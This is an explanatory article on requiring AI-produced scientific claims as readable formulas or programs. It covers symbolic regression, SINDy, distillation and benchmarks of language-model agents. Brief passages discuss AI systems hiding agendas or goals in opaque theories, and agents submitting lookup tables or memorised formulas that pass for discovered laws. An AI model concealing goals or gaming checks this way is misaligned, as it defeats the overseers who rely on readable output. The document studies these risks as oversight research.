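# Requiring readable formulas and programs as a way to oversee AI-generated science

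## What does it mean to require AI science to come as a readable formula or program?

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) both to predict measurements and to propose the laws behind them. Many of the systems they use are neural networks, which store what they have learned in millions or billions of numbers that mean little to a human reader. Other systems return an equation or a short computer program. Some researchers concerned with scientific method or AI safety argue that AI should present its scientific claims as equations or programs where possible, so that people can check the claims before relying on them.

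Planetary orbits are a good test case because physicists already know the right answer. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. The network has 109 million adjustable numbers and predicts the planets' next positions from their past ones. It does so almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in solar systems it had not seen. Johannes Kepler's third law, from 1619, describes part of the same motion in one line, P² = a³, where P is the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, in years, and a is half the long axis of its orbit, in astronomical units (roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

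The one-line formula predicts much less than the network does, but a reader can check it piece by piece. Years squared cannot equal astronomical units cubed, so the formula must omit a constant that equals 1 in these units. Restoring it gives P² = 4π²a³/(GM), where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the Sun, which shows that the short version fails around a star of a different mass. The reader can also check that the period shrinks to zero as the orbit does, and that it is one year at a = 1, as it should be for the Earth. The formula also extends to cases that nobody had in mind when it was written. Neptune, which Kepler never knew of, orbits at about 30.07 astronomical units, and the formula correctly gives it a period of about 165 years.

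Nobody can do any of this by reading the network's 109 million numbers. A researcher can run the network on chosen inputs, but each run tests only one case, and the network can't accept some inputs. Vafa and colleagues divided the space between −50 and 50 astronomical units into bins, so the network cannot represent a planet at 100 astronomical units. The formula gives that planet a period of 1,000 years.

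To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. On one sample of solar systems, the best-matching formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. The formula does not include distance. Other samples gave different laws, all nonsensical. But the same search recovered Newton's law from a control model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

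This failure can be avoided. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer continuous coordinates instead of bins, added noise during training and limited how much of the past it used for each prediction. The network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when it used a long history, but formed an internal representation of Newton's force when the history was short. So an opaque network can contain the right law. But Liu and colleagues knew which law to look for, and a user who sees only good predictions cannot tell the two networks apart.

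### What counts as readable

A *closed form* is an explicit expression built from a fixed, finite set of operations and functions, such as P = a^1.5, which is Kepler's law solved for the period. One task in *FrontierCS* (2025), a collection of hard problems for AI systems, defines one such set as the four operations of arithmetic plus the exponential, logarithm, sine and cosine. A closed form can still be too long to read, as with a neural network, which meets the definition because it is a finite combination of additions, multiplications and a few fixed functions.

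The more useful notion is an *inspectable output*: a claim stated as a formula or program that a person can read and test part by part. A program can contain loops and conditions that no closed form has and still be inspectable. To keep outputs within a reader's reach, methods apply a *parsimony constraint*, a rule that makes a search prefer expressions with fewer or simpler parts. In the standard statement of the problem, which *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) sets out, the search looks for the expression f that minimises

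squared error of f on the data + λ × C(f).

C(f) is the *complexity score*, the number a method uses to measure how long or elaborate an expression is. The constant λ sets how much an extra unit of complexity must reduce the error for the method to prefer the more complex expression.

Researchers have not generally agreed on a single complexity score. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) points out that they use "size", "complexity" and "simplicity" interchangeably but calculate them differently. The choice of score matters even for Kepler's law. Without powers among its permitted operations, a search has to write a^1.5 as the equivalent exp(1.5 × log a). The table compares the two versions on three scores defined in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026).

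| Complexity score | a^1.5 | exp(1.5 × log a) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operations, variables and constants | 3 | 5 |
| Depth of nesting | 1 | 3 |
| Summed size of all sub-expressions | 5 | 13 |

Whether a formula is short therefore depends on the operations somebody chose before the search began, and that choice partly determines which laws will look simple.

### Three ways to impose the requirement

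The oldest way to require a readable formula is to search only among formulas, so that any result is one. *Symbolic regression* looks for short mathematical expressions that fit the data. *Sparse identification* (SINDy) selects from a fixed list the few terms that reproduce how a system changes over time.

*Distillation* fits a formula or program to what a trained neural network has learned. A formula that faithfully describes a mistaken network is also mistaken, as with the nonsensical force laws that Vafa and colleagues obtained this way. If people go on using the network for predictions, checking the formula is a check on the network only to the extent that the two agree.

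The newest way is to set a rule for what AI agents, language models that write code and run analyses over many steps, must submit. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. An agent had up to 30 turns to study the data and then had to submit a closed-form law as Python code. Because code can hold almost anything, including a table of memorised answers, an automated check rejected submissions that relied on lookup tables or too many fitted constants. GPT-6 failed this check on 0.8 per cent of the tasks with real data, and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed it on 9.3 per cent.

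*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 22 simulated worlds with invented physics. The agents ran experiments, then submitted a Python law with at most five adjustable parameters and a plain-language explanation. To pass, an agent needed both accurate predictions and an explanation that matched an expert's marking scheme. The strongest agents passed in about half of the worlds, and the model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. Code that predicts accurately is therefore weak evidence that the explanation submitted with it is right.

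### Who argues for it, and why

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that AI is repeating the history of physics in reverse. Astronomers first predicted eclipses from cycles, without equations. Kepler and others then found formulas that fitted the data, and from Newton onward physicists derived such formulas from general principles. Early landmark AI programs for science, such as BACON and Eureqa, searched for explicit equations. The most prominent recent ones, such as AlphaFold for protein structures and GraphCast for weather, predict extremely well but do not produce explicit laws.

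Shalyt and colleagues see this as a problem of oversight as well as understanding. They write that systems that predict without explaining are "harder to supervise, falsify, verify". Scientists can trace a theory's failure to one of its parts and replace that part, but they can only retrain a network that predicts badly. Shalyt and colleagues base their history on a selection of famous systems. They attribute the trend toward prediction without explanation to incentives, and say that equation discovery has continued less prominently. Agents like those Huang and colleagues tested already go against this trend. Shalyt and colleagues also concede that some discoveries may one day rest on mathematics that an AI system cannot explain to people, in which case requiring human understanding would slow science down.

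Vinuesa, Brunton (a co-inventor of SINDy) and Mengaldo (2026) defend short expressions more directly in *Explainable AI*. They argue that a scientific explanation identifies causes and should be parsimonious, meaning as simple as the data allow and no simpler. Parsimonious models are easier to read, and they tend to hold up better on new data because they have less room to fit noise. Vinuesa and colleagues would give up some accuracy for simplicity. They cite Galileo's rule that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, which describes a falling leaf badly but isolated a principle to which later physicists could add air resistance. (Their other example, that Kepler's orbits were less accurate than Ptolemy's system, is wrong, because Kepler's tables were far more accurate. It would fit Copernicus better.) They also accept complicated explanations if people can build them up from simpler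 steps, and they would count a network as partly explained if it computes only one well-defined physical quantity inside a larger model.

AI safety researchers want readable theories for another reason. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One component generates theories, and another, a neural network, uses them to answer questions. Before any data are considered, each theory gets a prior probability that halves with every additional bit of length. The researchers therefore expect compact theories that people can read, with an opaque predictor only as a "last resort". They also expect the length penalty to protect against hidden agendas, because ten extra bits of concealed instructions would make a theory's prior probability 1,024 times lower. The penalty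 also applies to long theories that are true, until enough data outweigh it. Even when the theories are readable, they say, the answers will often remain uninterpretable.

Later versions of the design rely on readability to different degrees. In an overview from LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to build the system, predictions flow through a causal model that people can inspect. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, expect this to make hidden goals harder to conceal. The formal safety argument of July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), bases safety on how the training data separate facts from people's claims, and on a training process that never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The system can attach an explanation to an answer, but the proof does not require one.

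Readability matters more in proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI. These call for a proof, or at least a numerical bound, showing that a system will meet a safety requirement according to a model of the world. If that model is wrong, the proof may not protect anyone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks world models from 0 to 5 by the safety they would offer. A black-box simulator is at level 1. Level 3 requires models of cause and effect "fully audited by human domain experts", and one suggestion is to have language models write them as programs. The paper acknowledges that a model people can read may not be accurate enough for something as complicated as human behaviour.

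### The checking bottleneck

All of these proposals assume that somebody has time to read the formulas and programs. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes how scientists used to form hypotheses slowly, from theory, and could test a large share of them. AI systems now produce hypotheses in bulk, but checking them against established theory still depends on experts working by hand. Even at the old pace, errors could last a long time. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Adams announced that he had confirmed a prediction of general relativity, but his measurements were flawed, and decades passed before better experiments corrected them.

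A readable formula is easier to check, but readability does not reduce the number of formulas that need checking. Cornelio and colleagues count symbolic regression programs among the sources of the flood of AI-generated science, because these programs also produce many formulas quickly, and most of the formulas merely fit the data. If an expert needs an hour to check each one, a thousand formulas take about half a working year.

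Ranking the candidates by how well they fit does not reliably narrow them down. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of submissions to the same problem and asked whether the one that fitted better also met more of the scientific requirements for that problem. It did in 53.6 per cent of cases, counting ties as half, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The agents had the same trouble choosing among their own laws. Weaker models came up with laws as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones.

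A readable formula helps machines do some of the checking. The validity scores in that experiment came from a language model that read each formula and tested it with code, and it agreed with experts about as well as they agreed with one another. But experts had first helped write the requirements for each problem. Cornelio and colleagues would go further and have software test whether a formula follows from known theory, but so far this works only for certain kinds of problems in the physical sciences.

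### Three conditions

The strategy works only if a short, true statement about the subject exists, the search finds it, and a reader can detect a false one.

Physics has often met the first condition, perhaps because scientists can study many physical systems at one scale of size or energy at a time. Shalyt and colleagues warn that this may not be possible in much of chemistry and biology, and nobody knows whether protein folding has a short law.

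Finding a law is hard even where one exists. The longest formula in a common test set, drawn from physics textbooks, has 40 parts. According to *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to fill in that arrangement of parts alone. A computer that tested a billion a second would need more than four million billion years. Practical methods have to skip nearly all of the possibilities and can miss the right one. In the invented worlds of Wiemann and colleagues, agents failed consistently where the law involved something they could not see directly, such as hidden particles or an extra dimension.

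A search returns its best candidate even when it has missed the law or there was no short law to find. In either case, the reader gets a tidy formula that is false. Programs carry the same risk. *PatchWorld* (2026) warns that programs AI systems write to simulate their surroundings can "look interpretable while still encoding wrong rules". Some errors are easy to see. Anyone who knows Newton's law of gravity will reject a formula for gravity that ignores distance. But in a nuclear physics problem from Huang and colleagues, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance, a sharp peak at a particular energy, that does not exist. Nuclei do have resonances, so a reader would need to know which ones to spot the error.

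## How does symbolic regression produce a formula that a person can check?

In ordinary regression, a scientist chooses the shape of an equation, such as a straight line, and a computer works out the numbers in it. In symbolic regression, the computer has to find both the shape and the numbers. Many programs search by genetic programming, a technique from the 1990s in which a population of candidates improves through selection and random change. PySR, an open-source program by Miles Cranmer, is a widely used example.

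### From random trees to fitted formulas

PySR stores each formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables and constants at the tips. The tree for 1.4 × a has a multiplication sign at the top, with 1.4 and a below it. PySR can therefore replace a branch of one formula with a branch of another and still have a valid formula.

The search starts with a population of small random trees, each representing a formula. At each step the program draws a few formulas from the population, picks the best and adds a changed copy to the population. A mutation changes one tree, for example by turning a plus sign into a multiplication sign, slightly changing a constant or deleting a branch. Crossover swaps branches between two trees. If 1.4 × a and a² swap their constants, the results are 2 × a and a^1.4. The second is close to Kepler's law, although neither parent was.

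A formula with the right shape can still fit the data badly if its constants are wrong. On the four planets in the table below, a^1.4 has ten times the error of the straight line 2.57a − 1.59. The program therefore has to fit the constants before it can compare shapes fairly. Cranmer's *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023) describes a loop in which PySR evolves formulas through some rounds of mutation and crossover, shortens them where algebra allows, so that (a + 1) + 2 becomes a + 3, and then adjusts their constants. *Discovery of Interpretable Physical Laws in Materials via Language-Model-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), which builds on PySR, describes this adjustment as gradient-based, meaning that the program calculates how a slight change in each constant would affect the error, then moves the constants in the direction that reduces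 it. This adjustment turns a^1.4 into something very close to a^1.5.

PySR evolves several populations separately, so a mediocre formula that does well early is less likely to take over the whole search, but it still isn't guaranteed to find the best formula. Exhaustive Symbolic Regression, which Harry Desmond presented at a Royal Society meeting in 2025, instead tries every expression up to a set complexity. That limit has to be low because the number of expressions grows so fast with length.

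### Kepler's law from four planets

The table compares three candidate formulas for the law relating P, a planet's period in years, to a, the size of its orbit in astronomical units. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and observed periods. The complexity score, PySR's standard measure, is the number of operations, variables and constants in the formula.

| | a | Observed P | P = a | P = a² | P = a^1.5 |
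|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.723 | 0.523 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.524 | 2.323 | 1.881 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 5.203 | 27.071 | 11.868 |
| **Mean squared error** | | | 11.1 | 57.9 | 0.00001 |
| **Complexity score** | | | 1 | 3 | 3 |

All three formulas give the same result for the Earth, because 1 to any power is 1. Nearly all of the error in the two wrong formulas comes from Jupiter. P = a² drops out because P = a is both shorter and more accurate. P = a and P = a^1.5 both remain, because the first is shorter and the second is more accurate. They form the *Pareto front*, the set of formulas that no other candidate beats on accuracy or simplicity without being worse on the other.

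Because PySR returns the whole front, the user doesn't have to decide in advance how much an extra part of a formula must reduce the error to justify including it. If the search minimised the error plus λ times the complexity score, it would choose P = a for any λ above about 5.6 and P = a^1.5 for any smaller value. With the front, the user can see that two extra parts reduce the error about a millionfold. To recommend a single formula, PySR looks for the point where the logarithm of the error falls most steeply per unit of added complexity. With noisy measurements the drop is seldom so clear, and formulas more complex than the right one keep reducing the error slightly because they fit the noise.

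The small error that remains is also informative. The formula puts Jupiter's period about two days too high because it ignores the masses of the planets, and Jupiter's mass, about a thousandth of the Sun's, shortens its period by that much. A search that can tune the exponent freely will return about 1.4997, which fits these four planets better but hides the discrepancy. A reader who suspects that the exponent should be 3/2 can change it back and then investigate why Jupiter's period is shorter than the formula predicts.

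This search would fail with PySR's default settings. According to PySR's *API Reference*, the program uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division unless the user adds other operations, and no finite combination of those four equals a^1.5. The search might instead return the straight line P = 2.57a − 1.59, which has five parts and an error of only 0.08. A reader can reject this formula by trying it on Mercury, at 0.387 astronomical units, where it gives a period of about minus seven months. But the same four operations are enough if the user searches for a formula for P² instead of P, because P² = a × a × a.

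Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025) write in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* that a short list of allowed operations may exclude the right formula, while a long one makes the search slower and more likely to return a complicated formula that fits noise. They recommend using what scientists already know to narrow the search, for example by requiring every term to have the same units or the formula to behave correctly in extreme cases. They also warn that a formula that predicts well within the range of the data can fail badly outside it.

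### Extracting a force law from a network

Distillation runs the same search on the outputs of a neural network. This is useful when the data don't include the quantity of interest. For example, astronomers can record the positions of planets but cannot directly measure the force between two of them.

In *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph neural network on thirty years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the large moons. The network represents each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link, and calculates a force for each link. They assumed that moving the whole system does not change the forces, and that rotating the system rotates the forces with it. They built in Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and his third law, that two bodies pull on each other equally and in opposite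 directions. The network only had to learn the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance. When Lemos and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the learned forces, they obtained Newton's law of gravitation.

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained had none of this structure. Its predictions were accurate, so the problem became obvious only when they wrote its forces as a formula and got nonsense. Distillation can therefore be a useful test of a network even when the resulting formula is worthless as a law.

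Lemos and colleagues took their formula from the part of the network that produced its predictions. Vafa and colleagues, however, had to train their network further before it could output forces. Their formula therefore describes the retrained network and is only indirect evidence of how the original network predicted positions.

A distilled formula can also predict better than the network it came from. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained a graph network on simulations of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. They extracted a new formula from the network that uses the mass of surrounding structures to predict how concentrated a clump of dark matter is. The formula predicted better than the network on data unlike the training data. In such a case scientists can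 discard the network and use the formula, so they no longer need to check that the two agree.

### Physics built into the search

Lemos and colleagues stated their assumptions, whereas an earlier landmark paper, *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* by Schmidt and Lipson (2009), claimed to need no prior knowledge of physics. Schmidt and Lipson tracked the motion of oscillators and pendulums, including a chaotic double pendulum, and used genetic programming to search for the laws that governed it. The program recovered conservation laws, under which some quantity, such as total energy, stays constant as the system moves. It also found Lagrangians, the expressions from which physicists derive equations of motion.

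A program searching for constant quantities can also find many useless expressions that are constant. If θ is the angle of a pendulum, sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1 however the pendulum moves. The program so needs a rule for telling meaningful constants from trivial ones. Schmidt and Lipson's rule compared how the measured quantities changed relative to one another with how the candidate formula predicted they would.

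Hillar and Sommer showed in 2012 that this way of scoring candidates implicitly contained Newton's second law and Hamilton's equations, a general formulation of mechanics based on energy. The search could vary the form of each expression, but the scoring favored expressions that behaved as mechanics requires.

Their objection makes the recovered formulas weaker evidence that the same method would work in a field where nobody knows the equivalent of mechanics, though it does not make the formulas wrong. It also means that a reader can't tell from the final formula alone how much the program discovered, because the scoring rule does not appear in it. For example, the law that Lemos and colleagues recovered obeys Newton's third law, but this is no evidence for the third law, because their network could not have learned a force that broke it.

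### Language models that propose formulas

Language models can also bring scientific knowledge into the search. In the most cautious approach, the model sets up a conventional search but takes no part in running it. In the materials study, a language model reads a description of the data, chooses which variables PySR may use and limits the depth of the trees. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, give the model several roles. A "planner" can choose the operations and suggest starting formulas, a "diagnoser" studies what the best candidates get wrong, and a "repairer" revises the plan. They also optimise the instructions for these roles automatically instead of writing them by hand.

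*SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) gives the model much more freedom. Its agent writes code to study the data, then proposes a formula with blanks for the constants. A tool fills in the constants and returns the error, which the agent uses to propose another formula. The agent has up to 40 rounds of up to 25 turns each. Since a language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, the system stores the formulas the agent has tried and shows it the best ones at the start of the next round.

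At the end, SR-Scientist submits the formula with the smallest error on the data it was given. Unlike PySR's front, this final choice does not depend on the formula's length. The reader gets one formula, with no simpler ones to compare it to, so it is harder to tell which parts are needed.

*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps more of that information. The formula must be a weighted sum of terms. A language model suggests about five new terms at a time, and ordinary regression finds the weights. To measure each term's influence, the program sets that term's weight to zero, leaves the others unchanged and calculates how much the error rises on data not used for fitting. It keeps the six most influential terms and gives the language model a list of which terms it kept and dropped.

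For example, if the candidate terms for Kepler's law are a and a^1.5, regression on the four planets gives a weight close to zero to a and close to 1 to a^1.5. Removing a barely changes the mean squared error, while removing a^1.5 raises it from almost zero to about 36. The language model does not choose which terms to keep, so it cannot retain one merely because it sounds plausible. To avoid settling too early on one line of development, the program explores a branching set of alternative formulas and concentrates on the branches that predict best.

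Saveliev and colleagues also tested one of their results in a laboratory. They applied the method to genomic data on RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA and often pauses as it does so. The search recovered known influences on this pausing and suggested a new one, DNA methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA. The researchers then treated cells and sequenced their genetic material, and the results supported the suggestion. This is stronger evidence of discovery than a benchmark can provide, because the researchers collected new data to test a prediction they already had. But it is a single case, and it supports a link between methylation and pausing more than the exact formula.

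### How much of the success is recall?

A language model that returns the right formula may have derived it from the data or memorized it from a textbook. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) reports signs of memorization in tests on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. When researchers simply asked a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for candidate formulas, the error fell sharply rather than gradually, as it would in a real search.

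The benchmark therefore has 239 problems that are meant to be harder to solve from memory. For 111 of them, called LSR-Transform, the researchers rearranged known equations to solve for a less usual quantity. With Kepler's law, this would mean asking for the Sun's mass, given a planet's orbit and period. The rest, called LSR-Synth, add invented terms to established scientific models. The main measure is symbolic accuracy, the share of problems on which a system finds a formula mathematically equivalent to the true one. In 2025 the best system achieved 31.5 per cent.

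Rearranging an equation does not prevent recall, because a model that has memorized the original can rearrange it too. Xia and colleagues left LSR-Transform out of their evaluation because their system reached a very small error on nearly half the problems in its first round. *AutoSR* (2026) recovered an equivalent formula for all six LSR-Transform problems selected for its test, each in under 17 minutes, but this result cannot show whether the system found the formulas by searching or recalled them.

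A better test is to remove the clues. In October 2026 a Tsinghua University group presented SRHarness, a system that gives language models standard tools for analysis and fitting, a lasting record of candidate formulas, and ways to restart or branch a search. The group ran it on LSR-Transform twice, once with the variable names and scientific background and once with neither. The table gives the symbolic accuracies from 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, and the equivalent number of problems out of 111. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

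| System and language model | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| SRHarness, DeepSeek-v4-flash | 93.69% (104) | 72.97% (81) |
| SR-Scientist, DeepSeek-v4-flash | 62.16% (69) | 39.64% (44) |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | – | 68.47% (76) |
| Codex, DeepSeek-v4-flash | – | 20.72% (23) |

Without names, SRHarness solves 23 fewer problems, a drop of about a fifth. SR-Scientist solves 25 fewer, a drop of more than a third. The systems evidently relied on the names as well as the numbers to solve those problems.

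They may not have remembered every one of those formulas, because names also carry information that a human scientist would properly use. Someone who knows that one variable is a distance and another is a force has good reason to try dividing by the distance squared. The comparison cannot separate that kind of reasoning from recall. The score without names may also include some recall, because a model can recognise a familiar relationship from the numbers alone. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because 机器之心 reports starting scores without names of 79.28 and 74.47 per cent in tests of which components matter, which are 6.3 and 1.5 points above the main result.

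The score without names is the better guide to how well the systems would find an unknown law, since they would have no formula to remember. It is probably still too high, because every answer in LSR-Transform is a rearranged textbook equation, and the systems are good at producing equations of that kind.

Memory can also stop a search too early. One problem from Huang and colleagues concerned the Beer–Lambert law, which says that the light a solution absorbs is proportional to its concentration and to the distance the light travels through it. The law behind the data had an additional part. All fourteen models recovered the published form, but none recovered the full law. A reader who knows the textbook law would probably make the same mistake, because the incomplete formula matches it.

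PySR is a useful comparison because it cannot read variable names and so cannot use them to recall formulas. In *Think like a Scientist* (2026), PySR with a long search and many permitted operations had higher symbolic accuracy on LSR-Transform than LLM-SR, an earlier system in which a language model proposes the formulas. It also beat a single run of the paper's own agent. The agent scored higher than PySR, at 42.34 per cent, only when it could take the best of three runs. These agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, and SRHarness has since done far better.

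In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the invented problems require scientific knowledge. They built a simple program that is given no information about what the variables mean. It has a fixed list of between 10 and 60 terms, such as powers, exponentials, sines and products of variables. Starting from the variables, it adds whichever term reduces the error most, refits all the constants and repeats up to five times. They counted a problem as solved if more than 95 per cent of the predictions on new data from the same range were within 1 per cent of the true values. The program solved 77.71 per cent of the problems, compared with 63.57 per cent for the best reported version of SR-Scientist and 29.46 per cent for PySR. The programs had different budgets and searched different kinds of formulas, so these results do not rank the methods.

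The more informative comparison changed only the source of the terms. The program solved 49.81 per cent of the problems with terms from a language model given the variable names, and 41.09 per cent with terms from a model that was not given them. Knowledge of the subject therefore helped the model suggest better terms. But adding those suggestions to the fixed list made almost no difference, because the list already contained most of what the program needed. When Yao and colleagues cut the list down to powers and products, the program solved 27.52 per cent of the problems without suggestions and 58.14 per cent with suggestions from the model given the names.

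SRHarness has since overtaken the fixed list on these problems, with 95.52 per cent predictive accuracy using a newer DeepSeek model. However, accurate predictions often come from the wrong formula. Yao and colleagues' program found a formula equivalent to the true one on only 19.77 per cent of the problems, under a strict test that required a language model to confirm the match all ten times it was asked. On most of the problems where the program predicted accurately, a reader would have been checking a different formula from the one that produced the data.

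## How does sparse identification find a system's equations of motion?

Equations of motion give the rate at which each quantity in a system changes, whatever state the system is in. Engineers need them to predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine on the way to Mars. Kepler's third law can't predict that path, because it describes the orbits that planets follow. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced sparse identification, or SINDy, to find equations of motion from recordings of a system.

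The method assumes that each rate of change is a sum of a few simple terms. The scientist first writes down a *candidate library*, the list of terms from which the method may choose. The computer then looks for coefficients that satisfy

rates of change = candidate library × coefficients,

or Ẋ = Θ(X)Ξ in the usual notation. Each row of Ẋ holds the rates of change at one moment, and the same row of Θ(X) holds the value of every candidate term at that moment. Ξ holds one coefficient per term for each equation, and a coefficient of zero leaves the term out. Because the unknown numbers only multiply the terms, ordinary regression can find them all at once.

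Ordinary regression rarely sets a coefficient to exactly zero, because almost any term helps to fit a little of the noise. Brunton and his co-inventors therefore used thresholded least squares:

1. Fit the coefficients of all the terms.
2. Delete every term whose coefficient is smaller than a chosen threshold.
3. Fit the coefficients of the remaining terms again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more terms drop out.

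The threshold is SINDy's parsimony constraint. Raising it gives shorter equations.

### Seven terms out of 168

The Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, is the standard example. It is chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting point soon lead to completely different paths. Its equations are nevertheless short:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

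Brunton and colleagues used a library of all products of x, y and z up to degree five, including 1, xy, x²z and z⁵. That makes 56 terms per equation and 168 coefficients for the three equations. Only seven coefficients are non-zero in the true equations, with two in the first, three in the second and two in the third. SINDy kept exactly those seven terms, and each estimated coefficient was within 0.03 per cent of its true value. For example, it estimated a coefficient of 28 as 27.998.

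The test conditions favored the method. The simulation supplied 100,000 points with exact values of x, y and z, and the researchers added noise only to the rates of change. The library also contained every term the method needed.

Their other main example came from fluid mechanics. Above a certain speed, a fluid flowing past a cylinder sheds whirlpools from alternate sides. The basic equations of fluid flow contain products of at most two quantities, but the onset of shedding seemed to follow equations with cubic terms. Researchers needed about 15 years to identify the transition and another 15 to explain the cubic terms. They found that the whirlpools change the average flow, which in turn acts on the whirlpools.

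Brunton and colleagues simulated this flow, using 292,500 numbers to describe it at each moment. They reduced these to three variables: the strengths x and y of the two dominant flow patterns, and a third variable, z, for the change in the average flow. SINDy returned equations with no cubic terms, similar in structure to those of the accepted explanation but with about twice as many terms.

SINDy was given the third variable, z, from the 2003 study that had solved the puzzle. It also needed recordings of the flow from before regular shedding set in. Without them, it returned a simple pair of equations with cubic terms, the form that had misled people. Once the flow settles, z stays very close to x² + y² in suitable units, so the product xz cannot be distinguished in the data from the cubic expression x(x² + y²).

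### Coping with noise

Most instruments record positions or concentrations, not rates of change, so researchers have to calculate the rates from differences between successive measurements, which magnifies noise. If a sensor reads a position every hundredth of a second with an error of up to 0.01 metres, the speed calculated from two neighbouring readings can be wrong by 2 metres per second. In *AutoSINDy*, Basiri and Nicholson (2026) measured this effect on five simulated oscillators. Noise of 1 per cent in the measurements produced errors of 28 to 62 per cent in the rates of change. With noise of 4 per cent or more, the errors were on average larger than the rates themselves.

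The *weak form* of SINDy avoids differentiating the data. It multiplies both sides of the equation by a smooth function φ that is zero at both ends of a short time window, then integrates over the window. Integration by parts gives

∫ φ (dx/dt) dt = −∫ (dφ/dt) x dt.

The right-hand side contains the measurements x but not their rate of change. The scientist knows the derivative of φ exactly because they chose φ. Integrating also averages out some of the noise.

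Another remedy is to fit an *ensemble* of models to random subsets of the data, count how often each term appears and drop the rare ones. A reader can also use the counts to see which terms the data support only weakly, but not to find a gap that all the subsets share. For example, models trained only on regular whirlpool shedding would probably all include the misleading cubic terms.

### Fields, fractions and conservation laws

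Some quantities, such as the temperature u along a metal rod, vary over space as well as time. Partial differential equations describe them, and SINDy can find these equations if its library includes spatial derivatives. For the rod, it should select a single term and return the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x², where D measures how fast heat spreads. Spatial derivatives magnify noise too, so early versions were fragile. According to Vinuesa and colleagues, the weak form and ensembles made the method much more robust, and researchers have since used it to propose new equations for plasmas, turbulence and geophysical flows. *Dynamics-aware identification of governing equations from sparse and noisy data* (2026) lists cases that are still likely to need special treatment, including shock waves, irregularly placed sensors and varying coefficients.

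Fractions need a different extension. Suppose an enzyme breaks down a substance whose concentration x changes as dx/dt = 0.6 − 1.5x/(0.3 + x). No sum of powers of x equals this fraction. But multiplying both sides by 0.3 + x gives

0.3(dx/dt) + x(dx/dt) = 0.18 − 0.9x,

which is a sum of simple terms if the library includes dx/dt and its product with x. The computer could satisfy such an equation trivially by setting every coefficient to zero. Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton (2020), in *SINDy-PI*, prevented this by putting one term at a time alone on the left-hand side. If that term belongs in the law, the result is short and accurate, and if not, it is long and inaccurate. On this problem their method tolerated over 100,000 times as much noise as its predecessor.

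Scientists can also build in conservation laws by restricting the coefficients. In the Lorenz system, for example, the terms −xz and xy do not change the total x² + y² + z², because their effects on y² and z² cancel. A scientist who already knew this could require the two coefficients to be equal and opposite. Vinuesa and colleagues note that such constraints can guarantee that a model is stable. However, the resulting equation is not evidence for the conservation law, just as a network with Newton's third law built in cannot provide evidence for that law.

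### Searching for the right variables

A law may be short in one set of variables and long in another. A video of a pendulum records thousands of pixel brightnesses, and no short equation relates them. Once somebody replaces the pixels with the pendulum's angle, a short equation can describe the motion.

In *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019), Champion, Lusch and colleagues automated this step with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. They trained the network and the SINDy equation together, rewarding accurate reconstruction, correct rates of change for both the compressed variables and the original measurements, and small coefficients in the equation. The scientist still had to choose the library and the number of compressed variables beforehand. Later work on the approach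 includes *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026).

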